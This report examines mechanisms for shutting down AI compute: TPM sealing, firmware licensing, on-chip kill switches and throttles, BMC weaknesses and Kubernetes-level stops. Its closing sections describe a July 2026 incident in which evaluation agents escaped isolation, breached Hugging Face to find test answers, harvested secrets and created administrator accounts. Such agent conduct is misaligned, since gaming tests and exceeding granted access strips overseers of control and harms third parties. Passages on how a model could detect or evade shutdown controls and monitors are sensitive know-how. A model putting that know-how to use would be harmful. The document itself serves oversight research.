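| Operating system | 178 | 119 | 178 | 474 |

The operator sealed the key to a register value of 119. With the changed firmware the register ends at 474, so the TPM doesn't release the key and the server can't read the weights, even though the boot loader and operating system are the same as before. A program could easily cheat the toy rule by adding one more fingerprint, 425, which brings the register back to 119. Real TPMs use cryptographic hashes because nobody knows a practical way to find such a fingerprint for them.

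Maintenance can stop a TPM from unsealing a secret, just as sabotage can. wolfSSL's *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM* (2026) warns that firmware updates, new kernels and boot loader patches all change the register values, so a secret sealed before an update may fail to unseal afterward. An operator who forgets this can lock the company out of its own model with a routine patch. TPMs also let the holder of a chosen signing key approve new register values in advance. The secret can then be unsealed after an approved update, but anyone who obtains the key can also approve a bad configuration.

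Sealing works inside one machine, while attestation lets another computer check that machine. The TPM signs its register values and sends them to the other computer, which compares them with the expected values. Intel describes the purpose of attestation as proving that the platform started in a trustworthy state. A company could keep the key to its weights on a separate server and release it only to machines that pass this check. An auditor can also use the registers to check whether someone has edited the boot log, because an edited log will no longer produce the same values, according to Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices*.

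### A TPM can't stop a running machine

The Trusted Computing Group says that a TPM "cannot control the software that is running on a PC." The TPM stores the record and the keys, and other software determines what is done with them.

This is a serious limit for shutdown. A server that started normally this morning already has the disk key in memory, so if someone changes the stored firmware at noon, the TPM has nothing to withhold until the next restart. The TPM also won't act when a model misbehaves on unaltered software. It measures what started, not how the model behaves, so the record matches and the TPM releases the key as usual. Weights that load after the kernel don't appear in the record unless the operator arranges to measure them.

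A TPM therefore has to be paired with another mechanism. An operator could force a server off through its BMC and rely on the sealed key to keep altered software from reading the weights at the next start. If the software is unaltered, the operator also has to withdraw the key, or the same model will be running again within minutes.

### Licenses that run out

Offline licensing puts a dead-man's switch into the accelerator's firmware. Petrie credits the idea to two broad surveys from January 2024, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers and the other by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, though Petrie's own 2024 paper is sometimes taken as its origin. That paper contributed a detailed design for a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

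The design needs three hardware features. Firmware verification stops an owner from loading firmware modified to remove the license check, and rollback protection stops the owner from returning to a release that predates the check. The third is memory that keeps its contents without power and is hard for an attacker to modify. The chip stores a unique device number there and records which licenses it has already used.

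A chip owner first collects the device numbers and sends them to the regulator. The owner can email them, so the chips never have to be online. If the regulator approves, it issues a license for each chip, which is a small file containing the device number, a license number and the allowance in clock cycles. The regulator signs the file with its private key.

At startup, after secure boot, the chip checks for a valid license. The license must have the chip's own device number, a license number higher than any the chip has used before, a reasonable allowance, and a genuine signature. Suppose chip 7 has already used licenses up to number 14. It accepts license 15 if the regulator issued it for chip 7, but rejects a second copy of license 14 or a license 15 issued for chip 8. When the chip accepts a license, it records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as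 the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If there isn't one, it reports an error and does not compute.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under seven days. Clock cycles are a crude measure, since they don't distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to turn chips on or off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sets out finer measures, such as arithmetic operations or traffic between chips, and suggests metering several at once so that comparing the readings would reveal tampering with one of them.

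A regulator can stop the chips by issuing no more licenses, but the chips keep working until their current licenses run out. Owners can also save up unused licenses. To limit this, Petrie suggests that before issuing new licenses, regulators demand attestation that no earlier ones remain.

Licenses may have to last even longer because the chip's memory is limited. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits in the one-way memory used for rollback protection. If there are 100 and each license uses one, a chip with a five-year life can accept a license about every 18 days. With 30 bits, it can accept one about every two months. Alternatively, the chip could send a new request containing random data each time it needs permission. This removes the need for a stored record but makes the exchange more complicated.

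A chip loses whatever remains of its current license when it powers off. Petrie treats this as a drawback for owners, who would lose days of paid computing to a brief outage. In an emergency, however, an authority that had stopped issuing licenses could use it to halt computing sooner, by having operators power-cycle their servers through the BMCs. Only chips with unused licenses in storage would start computing again.

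### A year to deploy, and the trouble with firmware

Petrie claimed that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year. A proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six, while a design with new hardware would take two to four years. Petrie based this claim on a comparison with NVIDIA's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining. Offline licensing ought to be simpler because, unlike that restriction, it doesn't have to recognize a particular kind of work.

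Petrie acknowledges that the estimate is rough because the details of the chips aren't public. NVIDIA's product brief implies that the H100 has all three features, but it doesn't show how much secure memory is free. Installing the firmware on chips already sold may take longer than the engineering. New chips can leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and the minimum version already raised, but owners of existing chips have to install an update that takes away their freedom to use them. Petrie suggests legal compulsion where possible and otherwise incentives, such as making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty.

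Physical attack is a more serious problem. The 2024 paper conceded that firmware on unchanged hardware was open to it, but argued that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable if the concern is a smuggler carrying out a large training run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the weakness more weight. It warns that firmware mechanisms could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure, and proposes embedding thousands of switches in each chip instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that firmware licensing could be introduced relatively quickly but may not withstand actors with ample resources.

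Two private keys are also points of failure. Anyone who obtains the regulator's key can issue licenses at will. The manufacturer's signing key is just as sensitive, since its holder could sign firmware that has no license check. Requiring several regulators to sign each license would reduce the first risk but not the second.

It is hard to judge how well the existing security on these chips would enforce licensing, because chip makers have mostly tried to protect users from outsiders. With licensing, the attacker may be the user, who may be able to work on the chip in a laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the suitability of existing secure boot for licensing as an open research question.

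### What companies have built

It isn't clear from public sources whether anyone has built or piloted offline licensing on an AI accelerator. In 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* described research on hardware licensing for AI as "nascent." Its example of a system already in commercial use was Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain chip functions. Intel's system shows that a manufacturer can sell hardware with some functions locked, but not that a lock would hold against a government or that customers would accept one that halts the whole chip.

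*Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes firmware changes as one of several ways to modify an accelerator, alongside software changes and new or retrofitted hardware.

US lawmakers have concentrated on locating chips rather than shutting them down. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips remain in authorized places. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes the option of checking through secure software or firmware. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and estimates the chip's distance from how long the reply takes. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. By July 2026 the House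 Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version of the bill, and an article reposted as Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that it would go into the Senate's annual defense bill.

A location check can give a regulator a reason to act, but it cannot switch off the chip, and the bill's supporters want to keep it that way. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. However, the sentence it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch," so under that wording a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

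### Flaws in the BMC

Data centers already use BMCs, so their weaknesses matter now. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium, the security firm that had disclosed the flaw three months earlier, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog.

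The flaw let attackers get past the BMC's login remotely. SecurityWeek reports that it has a severity score of 10 out of 10 and is confirmed to affect products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. An attacker could take control of the machine, install malware, change its firmware or damage the motherboard. AMI released patches in March, and federal agencies had until July 17 to apply them. CISA confirmed in its notice that attacks happened, but didn't say how many or identify the victims.

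An intruder who controls a BMC can switch a server off or prevent its owner from doing so. According to the NSA, attackers can also use a BMC to disable the TPM and secure boot. Shutdown, the TPM and secure boot can therefore all depend on the security of one small computer, which the NSA's Neal Ziring says defenders have "frequently overlooked." The NSA and CISA recommend stronger credentials, regular updates, checks on the BMC's integrity and an isolated network.

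### What software on the server could reach

A separate management cable doesn't fully isolate the BMC from the server it controls. On the B300, an administrator working in the server's operating system can read the BMC's network settings and change its address. The administrator can also set up an internal link to the BMC and use it to send the same Redfish commands that staff would send from outside. Those commands cover power, user accounts and firmware updates, though they require a BMC login.

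How much an AI system could detect or influence at this layer therefore depends largely on the rights its operator has given it. A model that only returns text has no access to these interfaces. An agent that administers servers might have the rights to change BMC settings, and if its files include a BMC password, it could also use the power controls. Even then, the B200 would reject firmware without a valid signature. NVIDIA's manuals cover human administrators, and the NSA's guidance covers human attackers. Neither shows what a model confined to an ordinary user account could detect.

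Software on the server can also query the GPUs directly. Lenovo's *Management options* lists NVIDIA's standard tool for monitoring and managing GPUs "in-band," meaning through the server's operating system. Under offline licensing, a chip that used up its allowance would report an error, so software using the chip could learn why it had stopped. Petrie analyzes attacks by owners who tamper with their chips but not attacks by the model, which leaves open whether an AI system could interfere with the meter.

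A baseboard management controller (BMC) powers off only its own server, so a copy of the model on another server keeps running even if no one tampers with the BMC. Offline licensing would reach further, because a chip without a license is useless wherever someone moves it. But it covers only chips that have the licensing firmware, and a model can run on any suitable chip without it.

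## Off-switches built into the chip

Firmware licensing is weakest against an owner who can take the chip to a laboratory. Several researchers have therefore designed switches that are part of the chip's circuits, so that removing one would damage the chip. So far these designs exist only as papers, simulations and test circuits.

### Seals, armor and alarms

Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has opened it, as a broken seal does. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open or alter. Tamper-responding hardware detects an intrusion as it happens and reacts, usually by erasing its secrets.

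The best-protected hardware security modules (HSMs), sealed devices that store cryptographic keys, erase those keys when they detect a break-in. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can work. A fine conductor winds through the walls of the enclosure, and a circuit continuously measures its electrical properties. If the conductor breaks, the measurement changes and triggers the erasure. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone disconnects the power. Testing for Level 4, the highest rating under the US security standard FIPS 140-3, covers the physical defenses of enclosures like these. IBM and Private Machines were selling devices with that rating in 2024.

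Accelerators are harder to protect than hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM can erase the keys a thief wants, but someone who steals an accelerator wants its computing power, so its tamper response has to disable the chip itself.

Seals are simpler to make because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that existing H100s could be modified to have them. But a seal can't stop misuse, so it helps only where inspectors can visit and the response to misuse can wait until they do.

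### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design relies mainly on resistance to tampering. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator. Each block does a simple task the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending a data packet left or right depending on the first bit of its address. A block without current authorization stops doing its task, which makes the chip's results wrong.

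To get permission, a block generates a random 128-bit number called a challenge. The chip collects the challenges from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to an authorizer, such as a national regulator or a group of countries. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to sign a license valid only for that block's challenge. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds an allowance to its counter. The counter starts at zero when the chip powers on and drops by one with each operation. When it reaches zero again, the block stops.

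Suppose a block issues the challenge 5210 and receives a license worth 1,000 operations. After 600 operations, the counter reads 400. If someone then cuts the power, the counter returns to zero and the block issues a new challenge, say 8847. The old license no longer works because it was issued for challenge 5210.

Each block is a dead-man's switch. Petrie chose this design because no stop signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

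An attacker usually needs to find only one way into a computer system, but to use a locked chip, they would have to disable most of its security blocks without harming the working circuits right beside them. The blocks hold only a public key, so an attacker who examines one finds no secret to copy. Checks at random times make it harder to disturb many blocks at once. Petrie also wants auditors to examine the chip's layout and confirm that every path through it passes several blocks.

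Chips could mix several kinds of block, so that a single mathematical discovery would not unlock them all. One kind uses no cryptography: the block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each challenge asks for 50 of them. About 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had recorded all the revealed bits would know about half of the next answer and have to guess the other 25 bits. At one guess per second, trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations would take a little over a year.

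Petrie presents a design and an analysis of attacks, but no working prototype. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and adding the blocks would complicate both. A flawed block could also stop a chip that its owner has a right to use.

### Checking the numbers

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. The paper's area estimate is therefore right if transistors in the blocks take up about as much room as those elsewhere on the chip.

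A second calculation contains a slip. It estimates the chance that a new challenge happens to match one that already has a license, which would let an owner use the old license again. The footnote assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licenses per block per day and five years of use:

10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> licenses

The paper gives 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, about ten times the correct total. Its figure would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number in the area estimate. Dividing the correct total by the 2<sup>128</sup> possible challenges gives a chance of about 10<sup>−26</sup>, not the paper's 10<sup>−25</sup>. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because even if every block on those million chips drew a new challenge each second, the first match would take about three billion years on average.

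The number of blocks affects how much data leaves the site. Petrie puts the challenges at about 10 kB per chip and notes that operators of sites kept off the internet may worry about secrets leaking out with them. At 16 bytes per challenge, 1,000 blocks would produce 16 kB and 10,000 would produce 160 kB.

### How long a license should last

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so a site that loses its network connection has time to restore it. Staff could also send the challenges and licenses by satellite or carry them on a storage device.

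The same allowance delays a shutdown, because the design gives the authorizer no way to recall a license. If licenses last three days, a chip with a fresh license can keep working for almost three days during an outage or after the authorizer decides to stop it. Hourly licenses would cut that delay to an hour, but an ordinary network fault could halt a hospital's computers before anyone repaired the network. The two licenses a day in Petrie's footnote would limit both the outage a chip can work through and the shutdown delay to about 12 hours.

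These times are for a chip in constant use. The counter measures operations, so a chip that is idle half the day takes twice as long to use up its allowance.

As with firmware licensing, power-cycling the servers shortens the wait because it resets every counter to zero. That doesn't help with stolen chips whose location is unknown, which is the case the design is meant for.

### When the opponent is the model

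Petrie considers attackers who have the chips in their possession. The main one is a secret, well-funded group, perhaps with a budget of $1 billion, that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A government with its own chip experts would be harder to defend against. An AI system that resists shutdown poses a different problem because it may have no laboratory but could be running as an agent with wide access to the host computer.

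Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, treat the model as an insider, though they also allow for human attackers. They argue that an agent needs broad access to be useful and runs in the same software environment as the restrictions on it. They therefore propose putting the control in circuits that no software can address.

The mechanism slows the chip instead of halting it. A language model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then writes its answer piece by piece (decode). Both phases depend on the chip's cache, a fast store for data that the processor will soon need again. In simulations, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced prefill performance by 80 percent and decode performance by only 3 percent. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode performance by 80 percent and prefill performance by 3 percent.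 Slowing both phases that much would therefore take both controls. Two other controls, which limit how fast data leaves the cache and how many accesses the chip's shared memory can handle at once, mainly slow prefill.

A chip that loses 80 percent of its performance takes five hours to do a one-hour job. That gives people time to investigate a long attack, but would do little about harm that takes only a few steps. Unlike a full stop, a slowdown lets other work continue. In Ma and Forzani's tests, the controls slowed five of six ordinary programs, such as scientific computing and graphics, far less than they slowed the language model. An operator who wasn't sure that a model was dangerous might accept a slowdown where a full stop would seem too drastic.

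The four controls require little hardware, with the largest needing about 10,700 one-bit storage elements. Performance settles at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper converts the longer figure to about 50 milliseconds, but at the simulated chip's 1,410 MHz it is 57 microseconds. All the slowdown results come from a simulation of NVIDIA's A100, an older accelerator.

Ma and Forzani describe the control as non-bypassable, but they assume, without testing it, that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the circuits. They also leave open what would trigger the off-switch. A circuit on the chip could judge the model's behavior, though this would depend on progress in understanding what goes on inside models. Or an outside authority could send a signed message, which a model or a person might try to block.

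### A stop order in the data stream

In the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a switch triggered from outside the chip. A trusted monitor sends an encrypted 64-byte message, and a module on the chip watches for it in the data being written to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can see. The module checks the message with a stored secret key and uses a counter to reject copies of old messages. If the message is valid, the module disables or slows the computation.

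Forzani built the module into detailed circuit descriptions of two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched as intended. The cryptographic part would take up less than one millionth of the chip's area. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be about one microsecond at the A100's clock speed, far less than a person needs to notice a problem.

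The module is so small partly because the design uses only one. Two of Petrie's security blocks would take up a similar share of an H100, and Petrie proposes thousands. Keeping the secret key in a single module means an attacker with a laboratory has only one target to break, but that matters less if the adversary is software with no physical access to the circuits.

Forzani also tried to disguise the trigger as ordinary English sentences. A language model represents the meaning of a sentence as a long list of numbers, and those numbers carried the message. The disguise was imperfect because a test of how predictable the text was could pick out the sentences, and the decoding program left a pattern of activity different from normal use. An AI system that looked for such signs might therefore detect that a stop order was coming, but it couldn't forge one without the key.

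Blocking the message has opposite effects in these designs:

| Design | Main opponent | What triggers it | If no message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's security blocks | People who hold the chips | The allowance runs out | The chip stops |
| Ma and Forzani's throttle | An agent with wide access to the host | A circuit on the chip or an outside message | The chip keeps its full speed, if the trigger is outside |
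| Forzani's module | A capable adversary in the software | An authenticated message from an outside monitor | The chip keeps running |

A designer could combine expiring licenses with an authenticated trigger. The licenses would cover stolen and disconnected chips, and the trigger would quickly stop chips that a monitor can still reach.

### A guard processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose a more flexible control called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each accelerator would share a tamper-responding enclosure with a secure processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor, which could block anything that broke agreed rules. The rules could require a license for large computations, limit the size of training runs or allow a model's weights to run only on approved chips.

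The guard processor could also act as a dead-man's switch. Authorities would issue firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and the processor would block any chip that had not installed the latest one. An update would need signatures from a set number of authorized parties.

The authorities could make the rules stricter with each update, which gives them a lot of power. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. That protects owners but weakens the off-switch, because an owner could keep small groups of chips running after the updates stopped.

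If the enclosure detected tampering, it would wipe the secrets on both processors and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip. GPUs also fail frequently, and staff have to replace broken parts without setting off the alarm. Putting several GPUs in one enclosure would be quicker to design but harder to maintain, and an attacker who defeated it would gain all of them at once.

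Heat is another problem, because GPUs give off much more of it than the security devices already on sale. Petrie and colleagues calculate that moving 700 watts from a GPU through 2 cm of copper would leave the chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. The chip could tolerate that if the outside stayed at 20°C. They expect that engineers can solve the cooling problem, but are unsure whether a government could defeat the best enclosures, or what each break-in would cost.

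The 2024 report estimated that the research would take several years. An early demonstration model was in development. It used standard parts, cost less than $5,000 per unit, and was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

### Stolen and destroyed keys

Whoever holds the signing key controls every block on a chip, no matter how many there are, so someone who stole the key could unlock the chips without opening them. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips.

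The proposed defense is to split the authority to approve licenses among several keyholders. If any three of five can approve a license, a thief has to steal three keys. A saboteur also has to destroy three, because the remaining two are too few to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but losing one key would then stop every chip. In general, if a license needs k signatures out of n, a thief has to steal k keys and a saboteur has to destroy n − k + 1.

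Petrie also recommends storing the keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit the damage from a theft to one batch. The public key is part of the circuit, so the manufacturer can't replace it after a theft, and the thief's licenses would keep working on every chip in that batch.

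### Nvidia's objection

In the Nvidia blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes that the company's chips contain no kill switches and never should. Reber calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and expects hackers and hostile governments to exploit it. Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars, so abuse of such a switch could cause harm well outside AI laboratories.

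Reber's post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and users lost confidence in the systems that contained it. Reber does not object to optional features that users control, such as remote wipe on a phone.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to the designs above. Reber criticizes secret controls and single points of failure. Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG design to be open source so that owners and rival governments can audit it, and they don't want the chip to send out any information without the owner's permission. Petrie's 2025 paper calls for audits of the final chip design. Inspectors would also take apart a sample of the manufactured chips to look for unauthorized changes. Because the keys are split, no single thief or official controls the switch.

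Audits and split keys only partly answer the objection, because buyers would still have to trust both the circuit and the people who hold the keys for as long as they own the chip. The switch has to be beyond the user's control, or a smuggler could turn it off. It is also permanent, since a software update can't repair a faulty circuit.

Foreign buyers have another reason to worry. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, a response to two think-tank proposals for chip licensing, warned that customers abroad would fear a US shutdown of their computing clusters. American officials had raised the same concern about Chinese control of connected cars and port cranes. Shared keys could ease this fear. If five governments each held a key and any three could approve a license, the United States could not halt the chips by refusing to sign. But it would have to give up sole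 control, and three governments refusing together could still stop everyone's chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the US bill on verifying where exported AI chips are, would not require any of these switches. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding the Act's text to the House defense bill. One clause keeps the Act from being read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would make a chip work only in certain places. The clause does not ban either one.

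Another clause preserves the government's enforcement powers under other laws. The Act does not mandate location checks that require physical changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States. The software check that the CAIS Action Fund favors would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, but a smuggled chip would keep working.

Nvidia's public and private positions on the location checks may differ. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him they could implement the safeguards. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially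 infeasible."

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that running the program would take ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). In July, lawmakers moved to put the act and two other export-control measures into the annual defense bill, and China denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

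By early December the Act was close to passing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signaled support for the chip measures for the first time. His was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the defense package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and expected to release the package within days.

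### What a model on the chip could do

Petrie does not analyze what a model running on a licensed chip could detect, including whether it could read the chip's remaining allowance. The design limits what software could gain by interfering with the exchange of challenges and licenses, because the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted. Withholding a challenge would only prevent the chip from getting its next license, and changing a license would invalidate its signature.

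Petrie doesn't cover how the authorizer decides which chips may run, so the paper doesn't address an AI system that influences that decision without tampering with the circuit.

Ma and Forzani accept that a throttled model may well detect that it has slowed down. They expect the model to gain little by rewriting its own programs, because the programs they simulated already adapt to the hardware. The model could switch to a simpler model that needs less computing, but they count that as success because the aim is to reduce what the AI system can do.

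A model could also keep running on a chip without the switch. Built-in switches would leave more chips uncovered than firmware licensing would, because nobody can add thousands of security blocks to a finished chip. Every accelerator made before the first protected generation would remain usable without a switch until it wore out or its owner replaced it.

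## Stopping jobs from the orchestration layer

The orchestration layer lets staff stop one agent's job while other work continues on the same machines, whereas power controls, BMCs and on-chip switches act on the equipment itself. But anyone with administrator rights over this layer can start jobs as easily as stop them, and some of OpenAI's agents obtained those rights in July 2026.

### Desired state

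An orchestrator such as Kubernetes runs programs across a cluster, a group of machines it manages together. Its control plane holds the desired state, a record of what should be running. Programs called controllers start or stop jobs until the cluster matches that record. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off until the room reaches the temperature a person has set.

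LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains how Kubernetes replaces a copy of a program that disappears. The API server, which is separate from the API gateway, stores the desired state and sends out notifications when it changes. A controller creates a replacement, and the scheduler assigns it to a machine. The controllers don't run the jobs themselves, so switching off the control plane would leave the jobs running and remove the usual means of stopping them.

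Kubernetes works this way so that services survive breakdowns. According to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, the component that maintains a fixed number of identical copies replaces any that end "for any reason", including the failure of a machine. If an operator switches off one server through its BMC, the orchestrator therefore starts the lost copies on other servers with room for them, as it would after a breakdown. To keep the jobs stopped, the operator also has to change the desired state.

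### Ten replicas

Suppose a company serves a model from ten identical copies, or replicas. If one misbehaves and an engineer ends it, the controller creates another because the desired number is still ten. If the engineer ends all ten at once, the controller creates ten more. To stop the service, the engineer has to set the desired number to zero, and the controller then deletes the replicas.

| What the engineer does | Desired number | Running at first | Running after the controller acts |
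|---|---|---|---|
| Ends one replica | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Ends all ten | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Takes one out of the set to study it | 10 | 10 | 11, counting the one under study |
| Sets the desired number to zero | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An engineer investigating a misbehaving replica can detach it from the set by changing its label (third row), but the controller will start a replacement unless the engineer also lowers the desired number of replicas.

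Setting the number of replicas to zero is easy to reverse. The textbook section *13.2 Updating a ReplicaSet* recommends it for temporary shutdowns because the record of the service remains and an administrator can scale it up again at any time. The shutdown may not be immediate because, according to Kubernetes, replicas can take a long time to terminate and may use resources in the meantime. Staff therefore have to check that the replicas have gone.

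Work that is meant to finish, such as a model test, can run as a Kubernetes Job instead. The Job's controller also creates copies as needed until the work is done, so staff have to end the Job itself, not just the process doing the work.

### The order of an orderly stop

Changing a number is enough to stop a well-behaved service. If an agent may have gone beyond its task, staff have more to do:

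1. Block new jobs. Otherwise the queue, an automatic schedule or a colleague who hasn't heard the news may start more runs while staff are ending the old ones.
2. Revoke credentials. An access token that a job has used can still work after the job ends, and another process may have a copy.
3. End the processes by changing the desired state, and confirm that they have stopped.
4. Isolate the network, so that anything staff have missed can't reach other systems.
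5. Preserve logs and checkpoints, which are saved states of a run, before anyone wipes or rebuilds the machines.

This order won't suit every case. If an agent is copying private data to an outside server, staff should cut the network first and look for the agent's credentials afterward. Staff should also protect logs before any emergency, because an agent that controls a machine may be able to alter the logs stored there.

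OpenAI took several of these steps on July 5, two weeks before its main response, after agents in a cybersecurity test overloaded a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had regained access to the internet. The leaders of the July 5 response carried out the stop competently, but they lifted it without knowing how significant the agents' unauthorized communication was. Another team had observed some of that communication in late May.

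### One job at a time

An orchestrator records and labels each job, so staff can stop a single run or every run of one kind. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. During the July response, it stopped its evaluations but kept its products available to customers.

Stopping individual jobs from the orchestration layer makes a shutdown easier to order, because a responder who can stop one suspicious test for an hour has much less to lose than one who has to cut the power to a building.

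But staff can stop jobs selectively only if they know which ones to stop. OpenAI's responders had to end the evaluation runs and also remove six programs that the agents had created in the cluster. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload in the model family involved was shut down. Six days later they found another version of the model in light use and shut that down too. A cruder stop further down the stack wouldn't have required a complete list of jobs, at least for the machines it covered.

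### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. They got around both restrictions, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that took thousands of separate actions over a weekend and got into several internal clusters. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was responsible.

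The test case for the orchestration layer came on July 19, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports two separate intrusions into the company's infrastructure that day. They involved different evaluation runs, so stopping one run would not have stopped the other.

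Agents gained much of their access to OpenAI's infrastructure while a security alert was already open. A security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. By 14:43, according to OpenAI, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. By 16:35 they had started a program in the cluster with privileged access to the machine it ran on. Staff began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

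The stop then widened over ten days:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Began ending active runs of the evaluation and disabling it |
| July 20 | Blocked new runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut outbound network access |
| July 23 | Reported all workloads of the model family shut down, and locked down the weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it |
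| July 29 | Shut down the remaining version it had found |

OpenAI also had to rebuild the cluster, because ending a process doesn't remove what it has left behind. In one of the July 19 intrusions, agents running on a different model regained administrator access to a shared service with the help of material left over from earlier agents' activity.

The incident is good evidence that agents can obtain administrator rights over an orchestrator, but much weaker evidence about whether they would use those rights to resist a shutdown. In OpenAI's account, the agents were trying to get answers to their test questions, and staff managed to stop them.

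### What OpenAI wasn't monitoring

OpenAI had monitoring that could have raised the alarm earlier, but it did not use it on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning and actions, covered many of the main training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The company had also left out its products' safety filters and automatic review, partly because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads". A test of computer break-ins with reduced safeguards might seem to belong in that category.

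OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after its investigators had improved the monitors' ability to find the kinds of behavior they knew had occurred. A new kind of misbehavior could be harder to catch.

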